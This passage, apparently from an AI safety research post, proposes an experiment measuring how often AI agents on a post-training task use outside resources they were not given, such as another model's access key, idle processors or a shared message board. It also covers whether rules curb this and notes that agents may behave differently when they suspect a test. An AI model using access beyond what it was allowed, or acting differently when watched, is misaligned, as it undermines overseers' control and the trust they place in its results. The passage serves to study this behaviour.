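These four cases came to light because somebody noticed them, so they can't show how often agents use outside resources or which ledger would limit that use, but an experiment could. Researchers would give agents a task like those in PostTrainBench on a closed network containing imitation outside resources: a finished model, an access key for a second model, idle processors and a message board. The network would record every use, so the researchers could calculate all four totals for each run. One group of agents would work without these resources. The other groups would have them and get either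 no rule about them, a clear rule at the start, or the same rule repeated every hour.

If the clear rule nearly eliminated outside use, unclear instructions would be the likely explanation. If only the repeated rule did, the agents had probably been forgetting the rule. To test the ledgers, the researchers would then enforce a cap on each of the four totals in turn and see which caps kept scores close to those of the agents without outside resources. To test pooling, they would compare groups of ten agents with and without the message board, at the same total budget.

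The experiment would need many runs, because the behaviour may be rare. If an agent uses an outside resource in 1% of runs, 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Based on Rank and colleagues' figures, a run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs at most about $57, of which $30 is for the processor. Three hundred runs in each of the four conditions would cost about $68,000, not counting the tests with caps or groups. The researchers would also have to check whether the agents recognised the resources as imitations, since an agent that suspects a test may not use resources it otherwise would.
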